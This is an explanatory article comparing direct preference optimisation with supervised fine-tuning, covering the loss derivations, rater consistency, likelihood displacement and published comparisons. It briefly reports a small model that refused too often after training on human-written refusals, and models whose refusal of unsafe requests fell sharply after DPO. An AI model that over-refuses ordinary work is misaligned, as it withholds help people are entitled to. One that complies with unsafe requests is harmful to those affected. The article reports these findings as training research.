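# Direct preference optimisation and supervised fine-tuning: when one rater's preferences improve a model and when they do not

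## The two training stages and what a rater supplies

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two ways to continue training a language model after it has learned from a large body of general text. SFT gives the model examples of good answers and makes those answers more probable. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. A rater, who may be a person or another model, marks the preferred answer in each pair, and training makes that answer more probable relative to the other. Developers often run SFT and then DPO. How much the model improves depends on the method, who the rater is, and whether that rater would give the same verdict twice.

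Both methods train a language model by moving probability from some answers to others. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one token, appends it, and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of the whole answer, written π(y | x) for an answer y to a prompt x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a three-token answer with token probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.02. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, which makes the products tiny, so researchers usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The model therefore defines a distribution over an enormous set of answers to each prompt, and two answers drawn from it will usually differ.

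### One prompt through both stages

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for developers, includes a customer-service prompt in which a customer who ordered a gadget last week asks when it will arrive. For SFT, someone has to supply a demonstration, a complete answer worth copying. A support agent might write two polite sentences that ask for the order number and offer to check the tracking. Training raises the probability of each token in that reply, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and this also makes similar replies more likely. The data doesn't include a worse reply for comparison.

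DPO does not require anyone to write a reply. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method, describes a procedure in which a model fresh from SFT samples two answers to a prompt and a human labeller picks one. In OpenAI's example, the chosen answer greets the customer as an "awesome friend", adds several emojis and asks for the order number or email address. The rejected answer is one curt line telling the customer to provide an order number. The prompt, the two answers and the labeller's choice form a preference pair. DPO then trains the model to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one than it is under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the start of DPO training.

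Before DPO, the usual way to use such verdicts was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers trained a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. Rafailov and colleagues replaced both steps with a single calculation on the pairs. They also point out that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, which matters if one person supplies all the data. However, the model writes both answers and the rater adds only one bit per pair, so the pair can't record that neither answer is what the rater wanted.

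SFT can use the same verdicts by training only on the chosen answers. This variant, SFT on chosen answers, is the fair baseline for DPO because both methods then use the same prompts, rater and preferred answers. If DPO is compared with SFT on unrelated demonstrations instead, you can't tell whether the method or the data made the difference.

OpenAI's example has no rater. Its script tells one copy of a model to be "outrageously friendly" and another to be terse and without empathy, then labels every friendly answer as preferred. The resulting 500 pairs are about as consistent as preference data can be. Real raters are less consistent, so a good result on these pairs is little evidence of how well DPO would work with real raters' preferences.

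### Why SFT usually comes first

OpenAI's current guide, *Direct preference optimization*, recommends SFT on the preferred answers, or on a subset of them, and then DPO from the resulting model. The reason given is that SFT teaches the desired patterns, which DPO then refines. The 2025 guide also claims that a model fresh from SFT already prefers correct responses, so DPO has to change the weights less, which makes training more stable, reduces overfitting and gets to a good result sooner.

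Neither guide backs these claims with measurements, and the one about already preferring correct responses looks too strong. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several pretrained models on chosen answers and found no significant rise in how often each model gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This did not surprise them, since chosen answers alone carry no information about relative quality. SFT seems to teach a model to produce answers of roughly the right sort, but not which of two such answers the rater would pick.

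A simpler reason to run SFT before DPO is that verdicts are most useful on answers the model might actually give. A model that has only seen general text may continue a customer's question with three more questions, and a preference between two such continuations teaches it almost nothing about customer service. People often want to reuse public preference pairs, which raises a version of this problem because the answers came from someone else's SFT model. If that model is available, Rafailov and colleagues use it as the reference model. If not, they first run SFT on the chosen answers to narrow the gap between the answers in the data and those their own model would give.

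*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in training a small model for Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. The team first used human-written refusals as the chosen answers to unsafe requests. The SFT model assigned that wording a very low probability, and training towards it made the model refuse too often and lose earlier abilities. Using refusals that the SFT model generated when instructed to refuse avoided both problems. This is one team's account of one model, but it fits the general point that better-written answers from outside the model are not automatically better training material for DPO.

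Recent work mostly keeps the usual order of SFT before DPO. *WildTrace* (2026) describes DPO as a step that typically follows SFT. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) train their open models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Limite 1B* (2026) instead applies DPO after distillation, in which a model learns to match a teacher model's token probabilities, and adds short SFT stages later, after reinforcement learning. Distillation takes the place of demonstrations here, so the model still learns by imitation before it learns from preferences.

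DPO is no longer the obvious choice for a developer with a large budget. In *Lecture 6* of his post-training course, Lambert, who helped develop Olmo 3, lists several other models from 2025 with a DPO stage. But he thinks that DPO leads to a solid model rather than the best one, and that most labs have the engineers to use a method that could produce a better one. OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning platform that its guides describe. It has closed the platform to new users, and eligible existing customers can start training jobs only until 6 January 2027.

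### Who the rater is

When one person judges every pair, the resulting single-rater data reflect that person's taste and lapses of attention. Such data are hard to collect in quantity. OpenAI suggests thousands to tens of thousands of pairs for DPO. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories and produced 821 usable judgements, an average of between nine and ten each.

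A pool of people overcomes the shortage by dividing up the work. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from 3,603 people in five countries who were told to rely only on their own opinion. The median participant completed 26 conversations. Pooled data mixes the verdicts of many raters without recording who gave each one. If it favours short answers on one prompt and long answers on a very similar one, we can't tell from the data whether one rater was careless or two raters each had a clear preference.

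In a majority vote, several people judge the same pair and the dataset keeps only the winner, so it records a vote of three to nil and a vote of two to one identically. The majority's preferences need not match those of any one rater. Suppose three raters rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each rater is consistent, yet the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. OpenAI asks developers to avoid this kind of circle in their pairs.

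The rater can also be an AI judge, and according to Lambert, most DPO data now carry labels from a strong model. One AI judge that labels a whole dataset counts as a single rater, and its tendencies affect all its labels. Fatigue doesn't affect its verdicts, but they may still be inconsistent. In *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), the judges tested often reversed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Developers also mix these arrangements. For the Bilibili model, an in-house reward model scored the writing answers, while people built the instruction-following pairs by hand.

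Public datasets make it difficult to study raters one at a time. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the vast majority either use a single rater or release only aggregated preferences. "Single rater" here means one judgement per pair. Different people may have judged different pairs, so the dataset as a whole may combine several people's preferences. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) required at least two labels for every pair, and kept only a small subset of one of its datasets because most comparisons had just one labeller.

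The supply has improved a little since. Jha examined four datasets to compare groups of raters on the same items, but two could not support the comparison. PRISM assigns only one participant to each conversation. Jha describes HelpSteer2 as providing aggregated scores without annotator identity, although *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) had already reported an update with the individual annotations. This scarcity may partly explain why there seems to be no published study that trains both SFT and DPO on several raters' data separately. Most experiments cover either the two methods or the raters, so conclusions about the combination are inferences.

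### Agreement with oneself and with others

Self-agreement is how often a rater gives the same verdict when shown the same pair again. Inter-rater agreement is how often two raters give the same verdict on the same pair. If Maria judges ten pairs on Monday and the same ten on Thursday, without seeing her earlier choices, comparing her two sets of verdicts measures her self-agreement. If Tom also judges the ten pairs once, comparing his verdicts with Maria's measures their inter-rater agreement.

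| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, Monday | A | A | B | A | B | B | A | B | A | A |
| Maria, Thursday | A | A | B | B | B | B | A | B | A | B |
| Tom | A | B | B | A | B | A | A | B | B | A |

Maria changes her mind on pairs 4 and 10, so her self-agreement is 8 out of 10. Tom's verdicts match her Monday verdicts on seven pairs, an inter-rater agreement of 70%, but the same verdicts match her Thursday ones on only five. Part of an apparent difference in taste between two people can therefore be one person's inconsistency, and separating the two requires asking at least one of them twice. Two raters who tossed coins would agree about half the time, so the baseline for agreement is 50%, not zero.

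Few studies ask raters to judge the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small test in which ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and made the same choice in 51 of 75 comparisons.

Raters can agree consistently with themselves or with one another and still be wrong. A rater who always picks the longer answer has perfect self-agreement, even without reading either answer. In *TaP* (2025), AI annotators agreed with one another more often than human annotators did, and they also agreed well with the humans. *TaP* takes this as a sign of reliability, which is reasonable, but models that learned from similar data can share a mistake.

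### What "improves" can mean

The most common measure of improvement after DPO is the win rate, which is the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Chen and colleagues call human win rates the gold standard, but warn that they are expensive and that the choice of workers can bias them. Because a win rate depends on the judge, a claim that a model has improved is incomplete without saying who or what the judge was.

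Improvement can mean that the training rater likes the model more, which that rater can test by comparing its answers to new prompts before and after training. Testing whether other people like it more requires the same comparison with different judges. On a task with a correct answer, such as arithmetic, improvement means getting more answers right, whether or not people like them. In the customer-service example, OpenAI uses an AI grader that scores enthusiasm from 0 to 4, and the model averaged 2.525 before DPO. A higher score afterwards would show that the model sounds more as the fictional company wants, but customers might still find the emojis tiresome and the delivery date could be wrong.

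In practice, a model can improve in one of these senses but not another. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave an AI judge the participants' personal memories and asked it to predict their choices. On pairs where the participant had a clear preference, the judge was right 59.6% of the time, close to the score for always guessing the more common verdict. The paper did not train a language model on such a judge's verdicts, but a model trained that way could plausibly score higher with the judge while the person noticed no benefit.

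Li and colleagues compared the Bilibili model after DPO with its SFT predecessor on more than 300 prompts, scored out of three. Writing rose from 2.469 to 2.593 and open-ended questions from 2.695 to 2.735, while knowledge fell from 2.218 to 2.123. They describe knowledge and reasoning as "essentially unchanged". That is fair for mathematical reasoning, which moved by about 0.01, but the drop in knowledge is about three-quarters the size of the gain in writing, so if one is noise the other may be too. The report gives no error ranges, and 300-odd prompts are not many for five categories. The average over all five rose from 2.295 to 2.318, a change too small to guide anyone who cares about only one category. Taken at face value, the scores favour the DPO version for help with writing and the SFT version for questions of fact.

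## What each method does with the same preference

SFT on chosen answers and DPO can start from the same preference pairs, but each method has its own loss, a number that training tries to make small. For a prompt x with chosen answer y⁺, the SFT loss is

−log π(y⁺ | x)

averaged over all the prompts in the data, with natural logarithms here and below. Each token adds its own penalty. In the earlier three-token answer, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the penalties are 0.69, 0.92 and 2.30, and the last token has the most room to improve. The loss reaches zero only if the model gives the chosen answer a probability of 1. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the chosen answer lowers the others as a group, and at a loss of zero nothing is left for the rejected answer, even though SFT never uses it.

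If the chosen answer to a prompt is sometimes A and sometimes B, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer appears in the data.

### From verdicts to rewards

DPO needs some link between a rater's verdicts and the model's probabilities, and the first half of that link is the Bradley–Terry model, a model of choice from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, or reward, r. The probability that the rater prefers A to B is then

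P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The answer with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the difference is 1, and a 90% chance if it is 2.2. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities. Because each answer has a single reward, the model can't represent circular preferences like those that a majority vote can produce.

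*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the preference probability over people, so that 90% would mean that nine in ten people prefer A. With single-rater data, the probability has to be over repeated judgements by the same person. A rater who independently picks A 90% of the time has a self-agreement of 82%, which is the probability that two of their verdicts match (0.9² + 0.1²).

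### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation begins with the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to find the model π with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it, as the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over answers drawn from π. Without this penalty, the best model would always give the answer with the highest reward.

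The first step is to solve this problem on paper. The best model is

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, rewrite the quantity being maximised as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π\*. The best model therefore starts from the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. A smaller β makes the factors more extreme.

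The second step rearranges the solution to give the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Calculating Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. This allowed Rafailov and colleagues to do without a reward model.

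In the last step, write g(y) = log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) for the log-probability an answer has gained over the reference model. The margin is

m = β × (g(y⁺) − g(y⁻)),

where y⁻ is the rejected answer. The probability of the recorded verdict is σ(m), and the DPO loss is −log σ(m), again averaged over the data.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected answer −115. Before training, neither has gained anything, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training moves them to −118 and −125, the gains are 2 and −10. At β = 0.1 the margin is 1.2 and the loss is 0.26.

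DPO matches reinforcement learning exactly only in theory. The match requires a model that can take on any set of probabilities and training that runs to the minimum. Azar and colleagues prove that the rater need not follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the two methods can produce different results under ordinary restrictions such as stopping early or penalising large weights. In their small simulation, the gap widened as the penalty on weights grew. They accept that DPO often works well, but think that the derivation can't explain its success and that people should judge DPO by how its loss behaves in practice. That seems right, and the rest of this section follows their advice.

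### What one training step changes

For one pair, a DPO training step moves the model's weights in the direction

β × σ(−m) × [∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)].

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. The first term in the brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer and the second lowers the probability of the rejected answer, both with the same multiplier. SFT uses only the first term, with a multiplier that stays at 1 however well the model has learned the answer.

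In DPO the factor σ(−m) starts at 0.5, falls to 0.12 once the margin m reaches 2, and rises to 0.88 if the margin drops to −2. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs where the model has moved the wrong way or has barely moved. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate. The factor can't distinguish between a pair the model hasn't learned yet and a pair the rater judged carelessly, which matters when raters are inconsistent.

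β appears twice in the step, once as a multiplier in front and once inside the margin. With a small β, the two answers have to move a long way apart before the margin is large enough to quieten the push.

### A rater who prefers A nine times in ten

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. One rater compares the answers many times and prefers A 90% of the time.

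In SFT on chosen answers, A appears nine times for every B, so the trained model gives A with probability 0.9. The DPO loss is lowest when σ(m) equals 0.9, which requires a margin m of log 9. Dividing the margin by β gives the log odds of A over B, so the odds are 9^(1/β). Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, the final odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the rater's odds raised to the power 1/β.

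The table applies these rules to raters with weaker and stronger preferences. Each entry is the probability that the trained model gives A.

| Rater prefers A | SFT on chosen answers | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.5 | DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 99.998% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 98.8% | 99.99999997% |

At β = 1 the odds are 9 to 1 and the two methods agree. At β = 0.1 the odds under DPO are about 3.5 billion to 1. SFT reproduces the frequency of the preference, while DPO with a small β turns it into near-certainty, even when the rater's choices are close to random.

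The agreement at β = 1 depends on the reference model being indifferent. If it had favoured B by 4 to 1, DPO at β = 1 would end at odds of 2.25 to 1 for A, or 69%. SFT would still end at 90%, because its minimum doesn't depend on where the model started. (Readers who go to the papers should check which way round β runs. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) multiplies the penalty by 1/β, so there a larger β allows more movement.)

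In this toy case, we can calculate whether near-certainty is an improvement. The same rater compares the trained model's answers with the reference model's, and identical answers count as half a win. The best possible win rate is 70%, which a model achieves by always giving A. DPO at β = 0.1 reaches that rate, and SFT reaches 66%. For the rater who prefers A only 60% of the time, the best possible rate is 55%. DPO gets almost all of that, and SFT gets 51%. SFT therefore achieves four-fifths of the available gain when the preference is strong but only a fifth when it is weak. So there is a good case for DPO when labels are consistent and plentiful.

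The case weakens if the minority verdicts are not mistakes. A rater who picks B one time in ten may do so through lapses of attention, and would then be happy with a model that always gives A. But the rater may also like some variety, which SFT preserves and DPO removes. In a simulation by Hu and colleagues, the preferences implied probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for three answers, but DPO with a very small β put all the probability on the first. They consider this a defect and propose a loss that recovers the proportions. It is a defect only if the rater wants those proportions, which pairwise verdicts alone cannot show.

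### Adding an answer that nobody rated

Real prompts have far more than two possible answers, and raters see almost none of them. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, give an example with three answers. The reference model assigns a probability of 0.3 to answer A, 0.2 to B and 0.5 to C. The data contain one pair, in which the rater preferred A to B.

The SFT loss reaches zero only when A has a probability of 1. The DPO loss can reach zero with A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 0.8. A, the chosen answer, is then less likely than before training, and most of the probability has moved to C, which the rater never saw. This is possible because the DPO loss depends on the probabilities of A and B only through their ratio, which is infinite when B is at 0.

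The original goal did cover C, since the penalty for moving away from the reference model applies to every answer. But the data contain no information about C's reward, and a loss built only from A and B can't keep C's probability from changing. Azar and colleagues similarly note that when the comparisons leave out some answers, infinitely many models minimise the loss in their own method.

Yin and colleagues also looked for this behaviour in real training, using three small coding models and 2,500 pairs. They tracked the log-probabilities of 500 chosen answers, the matching rejected answers and some variants of each. Under SFT, the chosen answers became steadily more likely. Under DPO, every kind of answer they tracked became less likely, especially the rejected ones. Running SFT first did not prevent this. Following earlier work by Ren and Sutherland, they think the lost probability moves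 to whichever answer the model already favoured.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the loss. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Their simplest experiments used a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", probability shifted to "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

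This happens because a model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. A DPO step moves the model along the difference between the chosen word's vector and the rejected word's. If the two are similar, most of what they share cancels out, including the part that means "negative reply". What remains may point towards an unrelated word or even an opposite one. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two answers. When they trained models on groups of 512 pairs, the models trained on higher-scoring groups always lost more probability on the chosen answers. The amount of different wording predicted little in these tests, although Pal and colleagues had suggested earlier in 2024 that the loss comes from pairs whose wording differs only slightly.

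DPO made two models less likely to refuse unsafe requests when it was used to train them to refuse. Each model wrote two answers per request, and an AI judge marked refusals as preferred. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The judge's labels were reasonable, but the two answers in each pair were too similar.

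Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss prevented the fall, and keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% gave comparable results, but refusal rates dropped again beyond that. Such a filter would leave too few of one person's few hundred pairs, so the SFT term seems more realistic for single-rater data.

None of these experiments used one person's preferences, but a rater who can choose between two nearly identical answers may produce the pairs most likely to cause displacement. It is unclear how much this matters in ordinary use. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement there is usually benign.

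### When each pair gets only one verdict

The 90% rater judged the same pair many times, but most datasets record only one verdict per pair. The observed preference is then 100% for one answer, even if the rater would sometimes choose the other. This makes the rater's odds infinite, and they stay infinite when raised to the power 1/β, for any β.

The DPO loss is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. It keeps shrinking as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it by pushing the two answers further apart. Hu and colleagues show that with one verdict per pair, neither the reference model nor β affects where DPO would end up if it ran forever. Azar and colleagues simulated this with three answers, comparing each pair once, and DPO drove the winner's probability towards 1 at every β they tried.

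Chen and colleagues warn against assuming that a rater who chose A once would always choose A. A single choice is only an estimate of the rater's preference. If the rater prefers A 90% of the time, one verdict in ten will favour B, and on that pair DPO will train the model towards B as strongly as it would have towards A.

In practice the model stops moving for some other reason, usually because training ends. β still determines how far the model has moved by then. Reaching a margin of 2 requires the odds between the two answers to change by a factor of about 7 at β = 1, and by a factor of about 485 million at β = 0.1. According to Azar and colleagues, reinforcement learning from human feedback keeps the language model closer to the reference, because the reward model it is trained on would need infinite rewards to fit one-sided verdicts perfectly and never reaches them.

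Every pair updates the same weights, which probably helps too. If a rater prefers the friendlier answer on nine out of ten similar prompts, a training step that fits the nine also affects the tenth. Early in training, the model may learn something like the 90% preference without seeing any pair twice. With enough passes over a small dataset, it can also learn the tenth verdict separately. This is an inference from how the training works, and none of the papers discussed here measures it for one rater.

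### A finite target

Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), to deal with one-sided verdicts. In the notation used above, it is

(g(y⁺) − g(y⁻) − 1/(2β))².

IPO's loss is lowest when the chosen answer has gained exactly 1/(2β) more log-probability than the rejected one, and it rises again beyond that target. For a single verdict and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the target corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1 when β = 1 and 148 to 1 when β = 0.1. If the 90% rater judges the pair many times, the contrary verdicts lower the odds at β = 0.1 to about 55 to 1, compared with 3.5 billion to 1 for DPO.

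The drawback is that IPO gives every pair the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) says this makes IPO push too hard on pairs where the real preference is slight and not hard enough on pairs where it is strong. A single verdict per pair doesn't show how strong the preference is, so a uniform target is at least a cautious choice.

IPO still has some of DPO's problems. Hu and colleagues found that it also collapses onto the favourite answer when β is tiny. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO, like DPO, limits the ratio between the two answers without keeping either one close to its original probability. Consistent with this, Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO as well. Azar and colleagues, who introduced IPO, tested it on toy problems with three or four answers and left language models to future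 work.

### How often DPO gets the order right

Chen and colleagues measured how often a DPO model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, which they call ranking accuracy. Given the pressure towards certainty, one might expect this to happen nearly every time. Their results date from 2024 and cover models from 2023 and early 2024, so they may not describe current models.

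On a standard set of test pairs, two well-known DPO models, Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, both ranked 42% of the pairs correctly. This is worse than guessing, partly because chosen answers are usually longer and each extra token lowers an answer's total probability. Adjusted for length, the figures were 54% and 53%. Perfect training would have given 97% or more at typical settings of β.

The loss can be low while the model still ranks the two answers in the wrong order, because the margin measures movement from the reference model. In the earlier example, the chosen answer started at −120 and the rejected one at −115. If training stops at −119 and −118, the margin is positive and the loss has fallen, but the rejected answer is still more likely. Chen and colleagues work out how low the loss must go before the order changes. At β = 0.1, it must fall below 0.47 for a starting gap of 5, and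 below 0.007 for a gap of 50, which is possible with long answers.

They also followed three models through DPO training on a public dataset of human preferences. In the run they describe in most detail, a model with 2.8 billion parameters had corrected fewer than 10% of its wrongly ordered training pairs when its loss on held-out data was lowest. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the gap between answers that the model already ranked in the right order. DPO therefore moves a model towards the near-certainty in the two-answer example, but real training usually stops long before the model reaches it.

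Stopping training early may be best. At first, ranking accuracy and win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose together. As the model moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the general writing ability the model had before fine-tuning. Someone training on their own preferences would need to compare the model's answers at different points in training, because the held-out loss can improve while the answers get worse.

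## Direct comparisons of DPO and SFT

Researchers have used three designs to answer different questions about DPO and SFT. Some train one copy of a model with SFT on the chosen answers and another with DPO on the full pairs, which shows what the rejected answers contribute. Others run SFT first and measure what a round of DPO adds. This is closer to normal practice, but the final model has had more training than the SFT model. Others fix a budget and compare ways of dividing it between demonstrations and pairs.

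Most of the preferences in these studies came from AI models or answer keys, so the results are only indirect evidence about training on one person's preferences. The closest thing to direct evidence is a clinical study in which one physician labelled all the data for two of the tests.

### The same chosen answers

*Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearest wins for DPO. Its models rewrote people's explanations of bad events to make them less self-blaming, for example by blaming a missed pay rise on the company's budget instead of a lack of talent. The models wrote several rewrites of each explanation, and an AI evaluator scored each rewrite from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The best and worst rewrites became a preference pair if their average scores differed by at least 0.5.

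For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, SFT on the chosen rewrites raised the scores for healthier explanations, less catastrophising and constructive coping by 0.08, 0.12 and 0.15. DPO raised the same three scores by 0.50, 0.32 and 0.70. Coherence fell by 0.19 after SFT and rose by 0.08 after DPO. SFT probably helped little because models could already write the chosen answers without any training.

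Zhou and colleagues overstate this result when they say it confirms that DPO is necessary and not merely beneficial. Both methods used the same hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), which may suit one method but not the other. The drop in coherence could mean only that the learning rate was too high for SFT. The study also used the same four criteria to select the chosen answers and to score the trained models. In a blind test without those criteria, a domain expert preferred the DPO model's rewrite in 84 of 100 pairs, but the other rewrite in each pair seems to have come from the model before DPO, not the SFT model.

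*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO and SFT in models that answer questions about images, using 20,000 examples from a public preference dataset for training. The size of DPO's advantage depended on the task. In one configuration, DPO beat SFT by 4.2 points on questions about text and charts and by 2.4 points on other questions that require close attention to the picture. On questions that rely mainly on scientific or mathematical knowledge, the two methods were almost level. These tests have known correct answers, so a judge's taste can't explain the difference.

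The pairs suggest a reason. In one, both answers say that a window has curtains, but one describes a floral pattern and the other describes them as white. SFT on the chosen answer trains the model on every word, including those the two answers share. DPO gets most of its signal from the detail that differs, which the model can only get right by using the picture. When Song and colleagues tested the image-processing part of each model on its own at classifying photographs, the DPO version was ahead by nearly two percentage points in two of their configurations.

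DPO and SFT are almost the same under some conditions. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) kept the chosen answers fixed and drew each rejected answer from the model as it trained. Lowering the probability of random draws from the model's own distribution has no effect on average, because the probabilities must sum to one. When β is small, the factor σ(−m) also stays close to 0.5 for every pair. DPO then reduces to an SFT step on the chosen answers, plus a small penalty for moving away from the reference model.

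Pan and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT. A reward model sorted five answers to each prompt into tiers from best to worst. The table shows their results, averaged over three runs, for one of two datasets, which has 41,633 prompts. "Conversation" is a length-corrected win rate on a standard automatic benchmark, and the other columns are scores on benchmarks for each skill.

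| Further training | Conversation | Knowledge | Following instructions | Truthfulness | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on the best answers | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, best against fresh samples | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, best against worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| DPO, best against high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
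| DPO, low against worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

As predicted, DPO against fresh samples scored about the same as SFT. Ordinary DPO, which used the worst answers as the rejected ones, beat SFT in every column. On the smaller dataset, with 4,603 prompts, it was ahead on four of the five benchmarks and 0.3 points behind on maths. But when the rejected answers were nearly as good as the chosen ones, DPO fell behind SFT on conversation and maths. So the choice of rejected answers can affect whether DPO beats SFT on the same chosen answers.

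Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found hardly any difference in accuracy between SFT and DPO. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with only 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions have the same meaning. In each of the 283,000 training examples, the correct label served as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. On held-out questions, SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone reached 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO reached 90.05%. They ran each version once and don't treat the differences as significant.

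The near-tie is expected from the losses. When there are only two labels, let z be the log odds that the model gives to the correct one. The SFT loss is −log σ(z). The DPO loss in the paper, which leaves out the reference model, is −log σ(βz). Minimising either loss raises z, and β only changes the scale. The rejected label adds no information because the correct label already implies it.

### DPO added after SFT

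The broadest test of this design comes from medicine. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on four tasks, one of which had two parts. For each task, they selected the best SFT model and trained it further with DPO, using the same preferred answers. Each cell in the table gives the score before training, after SFT and after DPO. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases that a model finds with the share of its positive calls that are right.

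| Task | Training examples | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying urinary infections (F1) | 300 | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Medical exam questions (accuracy) | 4,095 | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summarising discharge notes (score out of 5) | 4,500 | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Choosing who answers a patient's message (F1) | 1,300 | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.66 |
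| Judging how urgent a message is (F1) | 1,300 | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

The paper's results section gives Mistral's 0.52 as 0.58. DPO improved significantly on SFT in seven of the ten comparisons. The exceptions were both models on urinary infections, where SFT had left little room for improvement, and Mistral on urgency. DPO took roughly two to four times as much computing time as SFT.

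The preferences came from a different source for each task. For the exam questions, the chosen answer came from the answer key and the rejected one was a random wrong option. At least two physicians graded each of the trained models' answers to 410 new questions and agreed on 97% of them, so this is solid evidence of improvement. The evidence for the summaries is weaker. GPT-4 wrote the chosen summaries and a weaker model, Llama 2 7B, wrote the rejected ones. GPT-4 also scored the results, so a higher score may partly mean that the model had learned to write like GPT-4.

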